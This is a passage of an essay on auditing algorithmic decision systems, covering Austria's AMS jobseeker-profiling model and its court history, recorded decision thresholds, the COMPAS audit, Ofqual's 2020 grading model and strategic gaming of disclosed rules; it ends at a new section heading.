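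Caring for a family member subtracts 0.15, but only for women, as *Information That Matters* (2024) also records in its list of the model's inputs. The method document confirms this indirectly. It gives the number of possible combinations of characteristics as 81,000, but multiplying the categories it lists gives 108,000. The smaller figure is right only if men have no separate category for caring duties.

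Anyone with a calculator could work out the effect of these numbers at the 66% cut-off. If the man above has had one short spell of registered unemployment in the past four years, which adds 0.65, his chance is 68% and he goes into the high group. A woman who matches him on every other input has a chance of 65% and goes into the medium group.

Her lower score would have brought her more help, because AMS planned to concentrate support on the medium group. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper that used the AMS model in its experiments, says more generally that the model's biases would in theory direct more support to disadvantaged people. It adds that critics feared harm in practice.

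Jobseekers who scored below the 25% cut-off could get 90–95% of support measures but not expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Holl and colleagues' document did not include the 24-month equation that decides who falls below 25%, so critics could not calculate the effect of being a woman at this cut-off, where it might hurt her, but only where it might help her. The document also left out the equations for young people, migrants, people with interrupted careers, and anyone who had been registered for some time. AMS stated that the document contained all the criteria and personal characteristics in the calculation. It did list all the inputs, but it did not give all their weights.

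The document reports some results by sex. At the start of unemployment, 39% of men and 21% of women were in the high group, and 80% of the men and 80% of the women in that group went on to find the required work. The predictive value was therefore equal, which is one of the three constraints in the agency's version 5. About 8% of all the men and 4% of all the women were in the high group but did not find that work. The document doesn't give the overall share of men and women who found work, so a reader cannot calculate either sex's false positive rate. An institute with employment records could go further. WIFO (2022), an Austrian economic research institute, rebuilt the profiling to chart who fell into each group between 2014 and 2017.

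Holl and colleagues took the accuracy of the forecasts into account when setting the cut-offs, but they don't explain the choice of 66% and 25% by weighing the harms of each kind of error. Under the 66% cut-off, a jobseeker got medium-level support once their chance of failing to find work reached 34%. Running the formula backwards from that figure suggests that AMS treated failing to help someone who needed support as about twice as bad as helping someone who didn't, a ratio that might be sensible but that nobody had to defend. This calculation makes the crude assumption that support helps everyone who would otherwise fail to find work.

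### Five years in court

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, with effect from January 2021. It found no sufficiently specific law allowing this kind of profiling. Because only internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, it also considered the score an automated decision, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020, finding that advisers made the final decision.

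The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in December 2023 and sent the case back to the lower court. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had held that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) explains that telling advisers to question the score was therefore not enough to show that it didn't decide the outcome.

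On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time after examining what advisers could do. PPC Land reports that advisers spoke to each jobseeker before assessing them and could correct the system's result, and that the software could not undo their corrections. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting continued use. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, however, AMS had deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, losing nearly all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and its head said that AMS would not bring the system back.

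Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco identify three main issues in the 2023 judgment: whether AMS was acting as a public authority, whether it could lawfully process the data, and whether the score amounted to a decision. None of these concerned whether 66% and 25% were the right cut-offs.

### Thresholds recorded as policy

AMS could have lowered its cut-off from 66% to 60% without re-estimating its model, because the cut-off was separate from the equation. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes making this separation a rule. The model outputs only probabilities, and a policy file with its own version number holds the thresholds. Every decision leaves a record of the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final result.

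The record for claim 4127 would show that model 12 gave it a score of 0.34 and that it was sent to review under policy version 4, which set the threshold at 0.30. If managers lowered the threshold to 0.25 in version 5, an auditor could apply both versions to March's scores and list every claim with a different outcome.

Chandrasekaran's model answers yes, no or "to be decided", and it learns from labelled examples when to give the last answer and refer a case to a person. This weakens the proposal, because some referrals happen when a probability falls below a recorded threshold, while others result from a boundary in the model's weights that no policy file contains. Chandrasekaran tested the model on 44,597 short pieces of text, and it was right 82.6% of the time. This is evidence about the classifier, but it doesn't show whether an organisation under pressure would keep the policy file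 up to date.

A recorded threshold can also become outdated. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026), a threshold for automatic decisions stays in force only while recent audits support it. The paper considers payment fraud, where software approves transactions with low scores. Managers set a limit on the share of approved transactions that turn out to be fraudulent, say 2%. Staff check a random sample of the transactions the software handled alone. The system uses those checks to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, then adds an allowance for how much the risk may have grown since. If the total is above 2%, the threshold no longer applies and the cases go back to people.

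In Deng's worked example, the record for one day contains 6,643 checks that found 85 frauds and were 15 days old on average. With no allowance for change, the upper estimate of 1.906% is below the limit, so the software may approve transactions scoring up to 0.0373. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions, and 1.48% of those approved later proved fraudulent.

The margin in that example is very small. If managers had assumed that the fraud rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, 15 days would have added about 0.15 points, and the threshold would have failed at 2.06%. Over the whole test on that dataset, the same assumption cut the share of transactions the software could handle from 84% to 71%, and an assumption of 0.05 points a day cut it to 5%.

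Deng proves that past checks alone cannot guarantee today's error rate, so somebody has to choose this allowance as another policy parameter. In one set of simulations, an allowance half the size it should have been let unsafe thresholds through up to 61% of the time. There is also no standard value to copy. Deng expected an allowance of 10% of the risk limit per period to stop all automation on a separate set of synthetic bank-account applications, but 99% of them stayed automated. All these experiments used public datasets with simulated audits, so the cost of running such a scheme in a real fraud team is unknown.

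The housing agency would fail Deng's test because it never reviews claims below 0.30, so it has no evidence about them. It could change version 4 to use March's 20 spare reviews on a random sample of those claims. Even if all 20 were correct, the agency could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of low-scoring claims contain errors.

### What an auditor should find on file

For each threshold, an auditor needs the value, the reason for it, its owner, its date and the effect of a small change. The agency's entry might look like this.

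| Item | Entry for the review threshold |
|---|---|
| Value | Review at or above 0.30, using scores from model 12 |
| Reason | A needless review costs $120 and a missed error $280, including costs to claimants |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Date | In force from 12 January; check again by 12 July |
| Effect of a small change | At 0.25, 610 claims qualify in March, 110 over the cap. At 0.35, 390 qualify, and the agency misses about 29 more errors and avoids about 61 needless reviews |

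The value must be recorded with the model it applies to, because 0.30 can mean something different after retraining. The reason lets the auditor check the arithmetic, which here is 120 / (120 + 280) = 0.30. The owner should be someone with the authority to change the threshold, which is usually not the data scientist who entered it. The auditor needs the date to determine which threshold applied to claim 4127. A constraint needs the same five entries, plus its place in the order of priority.

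Organisations are most likely to leave out the effect of a small change in a threshold, since it takes some work to calculate. Auditors can use this entry to see which thresholds to examine most closely. If moving a threshold by 0.05 changes the treatment of three people, the reason for setting it where it is hardly matters. For AMS, lowering the upper cut-off from 66% to 64% would have moved the woman in the example into the high group, where she would have received less support. Holl and colleagues don't report how many other jobseekers were within two points of the cut-off.

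## The argument that auditing requires explicit objectives

Keeping a full entry for every threshold takes a lot of work. The usual reason for doing it is that nobody could audit the system otherwise, and the argument has three premises:

1. An audit needs a criterion.
2. For a particular system, the criterion depends on what the system is meant to do and within what limits.
3. Only an explicit statement fixes those things before anyone knows the results.

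If all three are true, auditing a system requires an explicit statement of its objective and limits.

The first premise follows from the definition of an audit. The third is about hindsight. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical real estate company that has hired fewer women than men. A rejected applicant points out that she has more schooling than the men who got jobs. The company replies that it cares more about work experience, which the men have more of. Her lawyers suspect that the company thought of experience only after she complained. Because the managers went by a general impression of who would be the best worker, nobody can prove what they were looking for at the time.

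A written objective would help to settle this, but other evidence might too. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, a firm says it built its hiring software to predict attendance because it values attendance most, but years of performance reviews and promotions show that it rewarded something else. These records contradict the firm's explanation even though nobody wrote down its real objective. "Only" is therefore too strong in the third premise, although a written statement is usually more precise and easier to find than a pattern in past decisions.

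### The trainer and the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues make the best case for explicit objectives, although they write about discrimination law rather than auditing in general. They argue that software should make discrimination easier to prove, provided organisations keep the right records.

The argument starts with a distinction between two programs that people often treat as one. The screener scores each case, and the trainer builds the screener from past cases. At the housing agency, the screener is the model that gave claim 4127 a score of 0.34, and the trainer is the program that produced that model from past reviews. People may not be able to follow the screener's calculations, but they chose the outcome to predict, the inputs to consider and the past cases to learn from. The trainer then builds the screener from those choices more or less mechanically, so an investigator can concentrate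 on them.

If the real estate company had used software, the applicant's lawyers could have asked for both programs and the data. Suppose their experts run the screener on men and women who are otherwise alike and find no difference in scores. They then discover that the trainer's objective was to predict sales in an employee's first year, and that this target puts women at a disadvantage. If predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage and barely change the company's total sales, the company would find its choice of target hard to defend.

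A gap between two groups can come from the target, the inputs or the training, or it can reflect a real difference that existed before anyone used the software. Kleinberg and colleagues show in an appendix that these parts add up exactly. Let D be the difference between two groups' averages. Let f be the true outcome, g the target variable, h the best possible prediction of the target from the available inputs, and t the trained model's score. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

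D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The equation must be true because everything on the right except D(t) cancels out. It is useful because it separates the effects of the target (first bracket), the inputs (second) and the training (third). D(f) is the real difference between the groups.

Suppose that claimants with a disability have an average score of 0.18 at the housing agency, compared with 0.09 for everyone else. An auditor could divide up that gap of nine percentage points like this:

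| | Claimants with a disability | Other claimants | Gap (points) | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: payment is wrong | 12% | 10% | 2 | 2, a real difference |
| g: a reviewer would lower the payment | 14% | 9% | 5 | 3, from the target |
| h: best prediction from the inputs | 16% | 8.5% | 7.5 | 2.5, from the inputs |
| t: average score | 18% | 9% | 9 | 1.5, from the training |

The real difference might exist because complicated rules on disability lead to more mistakes. The target adds three points because reviewers also lower payments when documents arrive late, which happens more often to people with a disability. The inputs add 2.5 points because they include how often someone has moved but not why, so the model can't distinguish a move to an adapted flat from any other move. Training on too few past reviews adds the last 1.5 points.

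The auditor can read the bottom row from the score log. For the third row, they would train the best model they could on the same inputs. For the second, they would ask the agency's reviewers to check a random sample of claims in the usual way. For the first, they would need independent specialists to check the same sample for errors in either direction.

An auditor who had never seen the specification could still produce the first and last rows. They would know that the scores differ by nine points and the true error rates by only two, but not where the other seven came from. This matters to the agency, because more training data would do little about the three points from the target. (A new target might not remove exactly three points either, since it would also change the predictions built on it.)

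The true error rate is the only quantity that can't be calculated from the agency's own files. Training software needs a target to run, so the code always contains one, but nobody has to record what that target represents. In the hospital software, the target was cost, which stood for medical need.

### The records this requires

Kleinberg and colleagues want organisations to store the choice of outcome, the candidate inputs, the training data, the training procedure and the screener, and to make them available for examination and experiment. Reading the code is not enough, because in general the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. With these records, an outside expert can repeat the training. If the expert's model predicts the stated outcome much better than the company's, the company either trained its model carelessly or hid something in it.

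They say the benefits depend on these rules and warn that, without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, retrain so often that nobody keeps a copy of the version that made a given decision. Keeping copies costs money, but American law already requires firms to keep a record of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. The records must also match the software that actually ran, and Joshua Kroll and colleagues have proposed cryptographic methods to prove that they do.

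Trade secrets are another obstacle. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, a summary of the argument, notes that companies will be reluctant to reveal how their algorithms work.

### Auditing people and auditing software

People can lie about why they made a decision, but Kleinberg and colleagues think a deeper problem is that people often don't know why. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. When the researchers asked participants whether the others had influenced them, they kept denying it. A manager who sincerely denies considering an applicant's sex could be just as mistaken.

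Nobody can rerun the manager's decision with one fact changed, either. With the agency's model, an auditor can set the number of recent address changes on claim 4127 to zero and see the new score. Past decisions may not help much in a small firm. If the firm has hired ten people in five years, there are too few cases to tell which of 20 possible qualifications mattered.

This contrast is a little too sharp. Researchers do test human decisions by changing one fact, for instance by sending employers invented CVs that differ only in the name. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews than CVs with African American-sounding names. Such experiments show a pattern across many employers, but not why one manager rejected one person, which a court may need to know.

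An auditor can learn more where people make the same kind of decision many times. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers used the officers' forms to estimate how likely each person was to be carrying a weapon. Among people with the same estimated risk, officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic people than white people.

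A more common method, which compares people who match on everything the officers recorded, gave a gap of only three to four points. It treats every recorded factor as a good reason for a frisk, including "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which hardly predicted weapons. The risk estimates could also be wrong, because nobody knows whether the people whom officers did not frisk had weapons. Jung and colleagues found that the gap would still be at least 7.5 points if the errors were as large as those caused by deleting 20 important items from the forms.

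The officers had no formula or threshold to disclose, so the study is a counterexample to the second premise if "what the system is meant to do" means a specification. But Jung and colleagues still had to know the purpose of a frisk. They chose frisks because that purpose is clear (to protect officers by finding weapons) and because the forms record whether an officer found one. They add that the method is much harder to use for college admissions, where decision-makers care about several things that are hard to measure.

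### COMPAS, audited without its formula

ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, the best-known outcome audit of software, also went ahead without the specification. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that the tool's maker, Northpointe, called its calculations proprietary and would not share them. Northpointe disclosed only the basics, such as that the tool's 137 questions include some about education and employment.

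ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how its journalists audited the system without explicit objectives. They used a public records request to get two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They had enough information to compare scores with outcomes for 7,214 defendants. They counted scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

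| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored medium or high, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those who scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

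ProPublica focused on the two middle rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test and argued that a score is fair if people with similar scores reoffend at similar rates, whatever their race. COMPAS roughly passes that test, with 63% and 59% in the bottom row. Because the two groups had different rates of rearrest, Chouldechova's identity implies that no realistic score could have passed both tests.

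The journalists did not need the formula to calculate any of this, but they used parts of the specification. The two-year period came from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as predicting a new offence within two years. The guide also suggested a threshold by explaining that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, instead of about twice as likely. The disparity appears with either threshold, but its size depends on which one the auditors choose.

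Without these documents, ProPublica could have picked a period and a threshold itself, but Northpointe could then have objected that the audit tested the score against an outcome it was never meant to predict. ProPublica avoided that objection by using Northpointe's own target, so the remaining disagreement was about fairness.

Northpointe's target did not include a standard of fairness, so each side supplied its own. This is the danger described in the third premise, since anyone who has seen the table can pick the row that suits them. ProPublica has a partial defence, because it took its method from a 2006 study of a different risk score.

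Suppose the county had required in writing, in advance, that a medium or high score be equally predictive for every race to within five points. COMPAS would have passed a conformance audit. ProPublica could still have published the same error rates and argued that the county had chosen the wrong constraint. The written constraint would have made clear that the dispute was about the county's choice, and given the county a reason to defend that choice.

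### Simple models and targeted checks

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows why it can be a mistake to go beyond explicit objectives and also require models simple enough to read in full. In the paper's model, a regulator oversees a lender that builds a credit score. The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator wants both accuracy and a smaller gap between the average scores of minority and other applicants. The regulator cannot take in a score built from hundreds of variables, and has two options.

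A regulator can oversee a lender's score in two ways. One is to allow only simple scores that use a handful of variables. The regulator can then see and control everything, but the score leaves out useful information. The other is to allow a complex score and check a simple summary of how it changes with a few chosen variables. The regulator sets the values that the summary must have, and the lender decides the rest of the score.

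Let L be the lender's ideal score and R the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should allow the complex score if a few variables can explain the difference, L − R, with less error than they can explain R. For example, the complex score is better for the regulator if five variables explain the difference with an average squared error of 0.005 and R with an average squared error of 0.020. If the lender and regulator disagree in complicated ways about almost everything, the simple score may be better.

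The usefulness of a summary for auditing also depends on which variables it uses. In one example, a manager scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. The company is worried about the gaps because they may be related to sex. A summary based on degrees could describe more of the variation in scores, but would leave the manager free to penalise gaps. A targeted summary, based on gaps, addresses the company's concern directly. When the concern is a disparity between groups, the best variables to check are those that best predict which group a person belongs to.

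Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex scores used 518 variables and the simple ones used five. The table shows results for a hypothetical lender that approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. Both gaps are in percentage points, and a lower squared error means better predictions.

| Score | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Squared error |
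|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The complex score with a targeted check almost eliminated the gap in approvals and predicted repayment better than either simple score, though the regulator's own simple score had a slightly smaller gap in average scores. In a second test, the regulator was worried about defaults in a recession. Targeting made little difference because the variables that best predicted default in general were similar to the ones that mattered in a recession.

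The study used data on real borrowers but modeled the lender and regulator mathematically. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does and knows what the lender wants. A lender with an additional, undisclosed aim could pursue it through variables that the targeted summary left out.

The result counts against requiring readable models but supports requiring explicit objectives. The regulator did not need to know the effects of most of the 518 variables, but to choose a targeted summary it had to know precisely what its own objective was and how the lender's differed.

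### What each kind of audit needs

The three premises show that the auditor's criterion has to be explicit. They show the same about the system's objective only when the criterion comes from that objective. The second premise rests on the false assumption that it always does.

A conformance audit checks a system against its specification, so the specification must be explicit, but only for the parts under audit. For example, an auditor could check the agency's rule against repeat reviews within six months even if the stated objective were just "pay people fairly".

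An outcome audit can take its criterion from a law, or from a purpose that everybody accepts, such as finding weapons. An explicit specification is then useful but not essential. It helps an auditor choose a fair test, as Northpointe's guide did, and trace a disparity to its cause. It can also save time, since, as Blattner and colleagues point out, evidence from results often arrives late. They add that bad decisions are hard to tell from bad circumstances. A bank with many defaults may have lent recklessly or been caught in a recession, and a regulator that had examined the credit score the bank used beforehand would be better able to judge which.

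An audit of the specification itself needs something to examine, but that doesn't have to be a well-written document. If the agency lost version 4 of the specification, an auditor could still recover the exact target from the training code and the exact threshold, 0.30, from the software. But the code would not show whether anyone meant to leave out underpayments. To find that out, the auditor would need a document or a person who remembered.

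Even this much may be impossible with a language model. Jung and colleagues note that when employers use one to assess applicants, its recommendations are not guaranteed to match any valid estimate of an applicant's productivity, because it is trained so differently from an ordinary risk model. If the housing agency used a language model to select claims, an auditor would find no trainer set up to predict incorrect payments, and would have to ask whoever wrote the instructions what they meant by "looks inconsistent".

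## Reasons for leaving objectives vague or thresholds secret

Whoever wrote "looks inconsistent" may have had a good reason not to be more precise. Perhaps the agency's managers could agree on those two words but not on what counts as an inconsistency. An agency with exact thresholds might want to keep them secret so that claimants can't use them to avoid a review. These reasons need separate answers, because a precise specification can still be secret.

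### Agreement without a shared purpose

The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each one deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence on how small changes in a sentence affect crime. The members therefore chose no theory of punishment and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

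Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the principle behind it. Such agreements let busy people with different values decide cases and live together. They are also easier on the losing side, because nobody has declared its deepest convictions wrong. Sunstein admits that the results can be bad. For example, the commission may have copied past prejudice into its guidelines.

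Many of Sunstein's examples are precise rules. People with no shared theory of punishment can agree on a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and an auditor could check whether the police enforce it. The argument therefore supports leaving an objective unstated, but not leaving a threshold vague. Sunstein also describes the opposite arrangement, in which legislators agree that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to work out what that means.

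At the housing agency, one manager may want to save money and another may want everyone to receive the right amount. Both could accept a hand-written rule to review any claim where declared and recorded earnings differ by more than 10%. To train a model, they would have to settle more of their disagreement, because training requires a target. The manager who wants to save money would want the target to count only overpayments, while the other would want it to count underpayments too.

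Vague objectives let governments avoid choosing between conflicting aims, as the economist Diane Coyle argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. During the pandemic, a government could set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it cared more about saving jobs or getting the money back. Ranking applicants automatically requires weighing those aims against each other. If one firm has 40 employees and a 60% chance of repaying, and another has five employees and a 95% chance, their order depends on how much a job is worth compared with a repaid loan. *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*, by Coyle and Weller, also argues that some of the hardest problems in explaining these systems concern the accountability of the organisations that use them rather than the technology.

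If the managers leave the objective vague, the data team will choose one for them, as happened at CarCorp. The software would then follow the data team's priorities instead of the compromise the managers had on paper. If the managers can't agree, they could keep the hand-written rule. They could also imitate the Sentencing Commission and train a model on past decisions, but the model would learn any prejudice in those decisions too.

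### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. According to the *Executive summary* (2020) by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, each student was to get the grade they would most likely have achieved. Teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual and the exam boards then used a statistical model to adjust the grades. Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), sent on 27 July, that the model was meant to make judgements consistent between schools and maintain standards.

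Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. Ofqual's figures that day showed that about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had submitted. The details of the method came out the same day in an interim report, which Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) describes.

Coyle explains that the published method gave most weight to matching the grades that each school's students had achieved in earlier years. If the best student in a subject at a school usually got a B, then in a simplified version of the model the student ranked first in 2020 would also get a B, even if all of her own work had earned an A.

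Very small classes had too few past results for this method, so the model excluded them and their students kept the grades their teachers had given. Wealthy private schools often have small classes, and many of their students were not downgraded as a result. The class size at which the model began to apply was a decision threshold. It had a sensible statistical reason, but it favoured students who were already better off.

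After a few days of protest, the government gave up on the model. Ofqual's *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) dates the decision to 17 August and reports that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. This rule meant the model could not lower any student's grade below the teacher's, but it ended the attempt to hold grades at their usual level.

Coyle blames a conflict between preventing grade inflation school by school and being fair to an unusually good student at a school with poor results. Coyle adds that the government had not publicly stated the aim of preventing grade inflation beforehand, and that if it had, statisticians might have warned about the consequences. This goes a little too far, since Ofqual did mention maintaining standards in its July letter, though it did not explain how much unfairness to individuals it would accept in return.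 In AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society blamed the lack of transparency for the distress of thousands of students.

People easily agreed on "consistency" and "standards" until students saw their grades. Publishing the method in May would not have removed the conflict, but people could have argued while there was still time to change the model. The failure may also have made other organisations more cautious. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* expresses concern that public bodies are now less willing to use such models for fear of a backlash.

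### Putting the compromise in writing

Some scholars welcome the pressure to choose between objectives. Coyle reports their argument that an algorithm predicting reoffending could do better than judges even under a rule that equal proportions of different groups get bail. Legislators could then debate that rule openly, which they cannot do when each judge privately balances safety against equality.

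Coyle accepts that openness about objectives might eventually be good for democracies. But compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and Coyle thinks it naive to expect a published objective to settle a conflict between people who don't trust the police or the welfare office. On this view, governments should make those institutions trustworthy before automating them.

Coyle is right that writing down an objective doesn't make people agree with it. But vagueness mostly suits the people who made the compromise, and in 2020 it harmed students who had no part in that compromise. Sunstein's argument supports leaving objectives vague less than it seems to, because it is mainly about judges, who decide one case at a time and publish reasons. Sunstein sees nothing improper in legislators arguing about ultimate aims.

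A specification can also state an exact target even when people disagree about the purpose behind it. Version 4 could include this note: "Managers disagree about whether reviews are mainly meant to save money. They have agreed to count lowered payments until July, when they will look at underpayments." An auditor could use that target without either side having to concede.

### Reasons that experts cannot state

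Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that requiring experts to justify their decisions to the public may also make them worse at their jobs. They have to use reasons that non-experts can understand, and many of their real reasons can't be explained that way. An experienced paediatrician, for example, can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, based on some combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact. If doctors could act only on reasons they could spell out, they would have to ignore part of what they know.

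Nguyen illustrates this with an example from the arts. Members of the US Congress criticised the National Endowment for the Arts, a public funder, because plays it supported had sold too few tickets. Staff who choose plays for their artistic merit might respond by inventing commercial reasons for the official record. If Congress checks the sales figures, the staff have to drop unpopular plays, although they can still pick the best of the rest. Eventually they may start choosing plays because they will sell, and stop using the expertise that the public pays them for.

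Something similar could happen to the housing agency's reviewers. Suppose an experienced reviewer senses that a tenancy agreement is forged but can't say why. If the form accepts only six listed reasons for asking further questions, she may let the claim through.

Nguyen's argument is weaker against audits than against publicity, because it is mainly about explanations to the general public. An auditor who knows benefits administration can follow reasons that a newspaper reader can't. Nguyen also thinks transparency is easier to justify for COMPAS, the reoffending score, because its developers had to decide questions of fairness, and knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on those. For example, they had to decide whether to use information about poverty, which improves the predictions but may lead to harsher treatment of poor defendants.

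Writing down a model's target does not suppress any hidden skill, because the target is already exact in the code. Damage is more likely earlier, when a team picks a target that outsiders can easily check. Nguyen describes how the US State Department judged countries' progress against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing. An auditor can find this mistake if the specification records what convictions are meant to measure.

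Unexplained judgment can also be bad, as with the "furtive movements" that New York police officers recorded. The agency could let its experienced reviewers choose 20 claims a month without giving reasons, then compare the number of errors found in those claims with the number found in the claims the model chose. Nguyen regards checks on results as less intrusive than checks on reasoning, but warns that outsiders may pick a poor measure of success. This problem is serious in the arts but smaller for housing payments, because specialists can usually work out the correct amount.

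### Changing the score without changing the person

People often change their behaviour once they know how an organisation will judge them. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. The decision-maker announces a rule, people alter their data if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense, and the decision-maker tries to choose a rule that still works after they do.

A college might want to give a $200 grant to every applicant who knows enough mathematics to score at least 70 on a test without special preparation. If it publishes this threshold, applicants can buy coaching in exam technique, which adds one point for every $20 and teaches no mathematics. An applicant who would have scored 61 can pay $180 for nine more points and collect $200. The college would then give grants to people it did not mean to help.

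The college could respond by raising the threshold to 80. An applicant at 69 would then need 11 more points, which would cost $220, more than the $200 grant, so coaching would no longer be worthwhile. The grants would again go to the applicants the college wanted to help. But one of those applicants, with a score of 72, would have to spend $160 on coaching to get the $200.

The higher threshold also fails if coaching costs some people more than others. Suppose applicants in remote areas pay $40 a point. One who would score 74 without coaching would have to pay $240 for the six points they need, and gives up. An applicant in the city who would score 71 pays $180 for nine points and gets the grant.

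But if the $20 buys real mathematics lessons, an applicant who goes from 61 to 70 has learned enough to deserve the grant. The college should then keep the threshold at 70 and advertise it.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing behaviour to affect an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to estimate. If an algorithm estimates people's health partly from the food they buy, someone who buys carrots and throws them away is gaming it, but someone who starts eating well is not. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally and point out that nearly everybody games algorithms, including students who take test-preparation courses.

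Gaming usually makes estimates less accurate, but it also gives people some control over how others judge them. It tends to favour people with money, education and few scruples about lying. Designers can counter it by keeping the model secret, making it more complex, changing it often or relying on facts that people can't alter. The last method can be hard on people because they cannot improve their scores. Bambauer and Zarsky show the drawbacks of secrecy but do not settle when it is justified, because they do not rank accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy.

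### When disclosure leads to gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that organisations exaggerate the danger of gaming. Disclosure causes harmful gaming only if the data are a loose proxy for what the organisation cares about, people can change the data, the benefit is worth the effort, and the change leads to a worse decision. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that lenders value prompt payment has probably become a better borrower. A job applicant who gets past a racially biased screen by changing the name on a CV may have corrected the employer's mistake.

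One of their examples concerns an employer that prefers tall people for stocking shelves. Telling a woman who is five feet one about this preference doesn't help her game the system, since she can't change her height, but it lets her point out that short people may be better at stocking the lower shelves. Similarly, AMS disclosed that being 50 or older lowered a jobseeker's score, and jobseekers couldn't change their age to raise it.

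Cofone and Strandburg also observe that people usually can't change the outcome a model predicts, so the fear of gaming gives an organisation little reason to hide its objective or target. The risk of gaming comes mostly from disclosing the inputs that people control and how the model combines them.

Some thresholds are riskier to publish than others. A claimant who knows that the agency reviews claims scoring 0.30 or above can do little with that number unless they can calculate their score. A hand-written rule to review claims where earnings differ by more than 10% is riskier to publish, because claimants would then know how much they could leave out without triggering a review. The systems that are easiest to understand may therefore also be the easiest to game. The agency could reduce this risk by reviewing some claims at random, so that no claimant could be sure of escaping a check.

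Organisations can often disclose a model's inputs while keeping their weights secret, or disclose the source of the training data without releasing the records. Cofone and Strandburg expect complexity to protect many models from gaming even when people know the inputs, because people would have to change several inputs at once without knowing how the model combines them. This protection may be weaker for language models that read applications, because rewording a paragraph takes almost no effort and an applicant with access to the same model could test many versions.

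### When secrecy protects the operator

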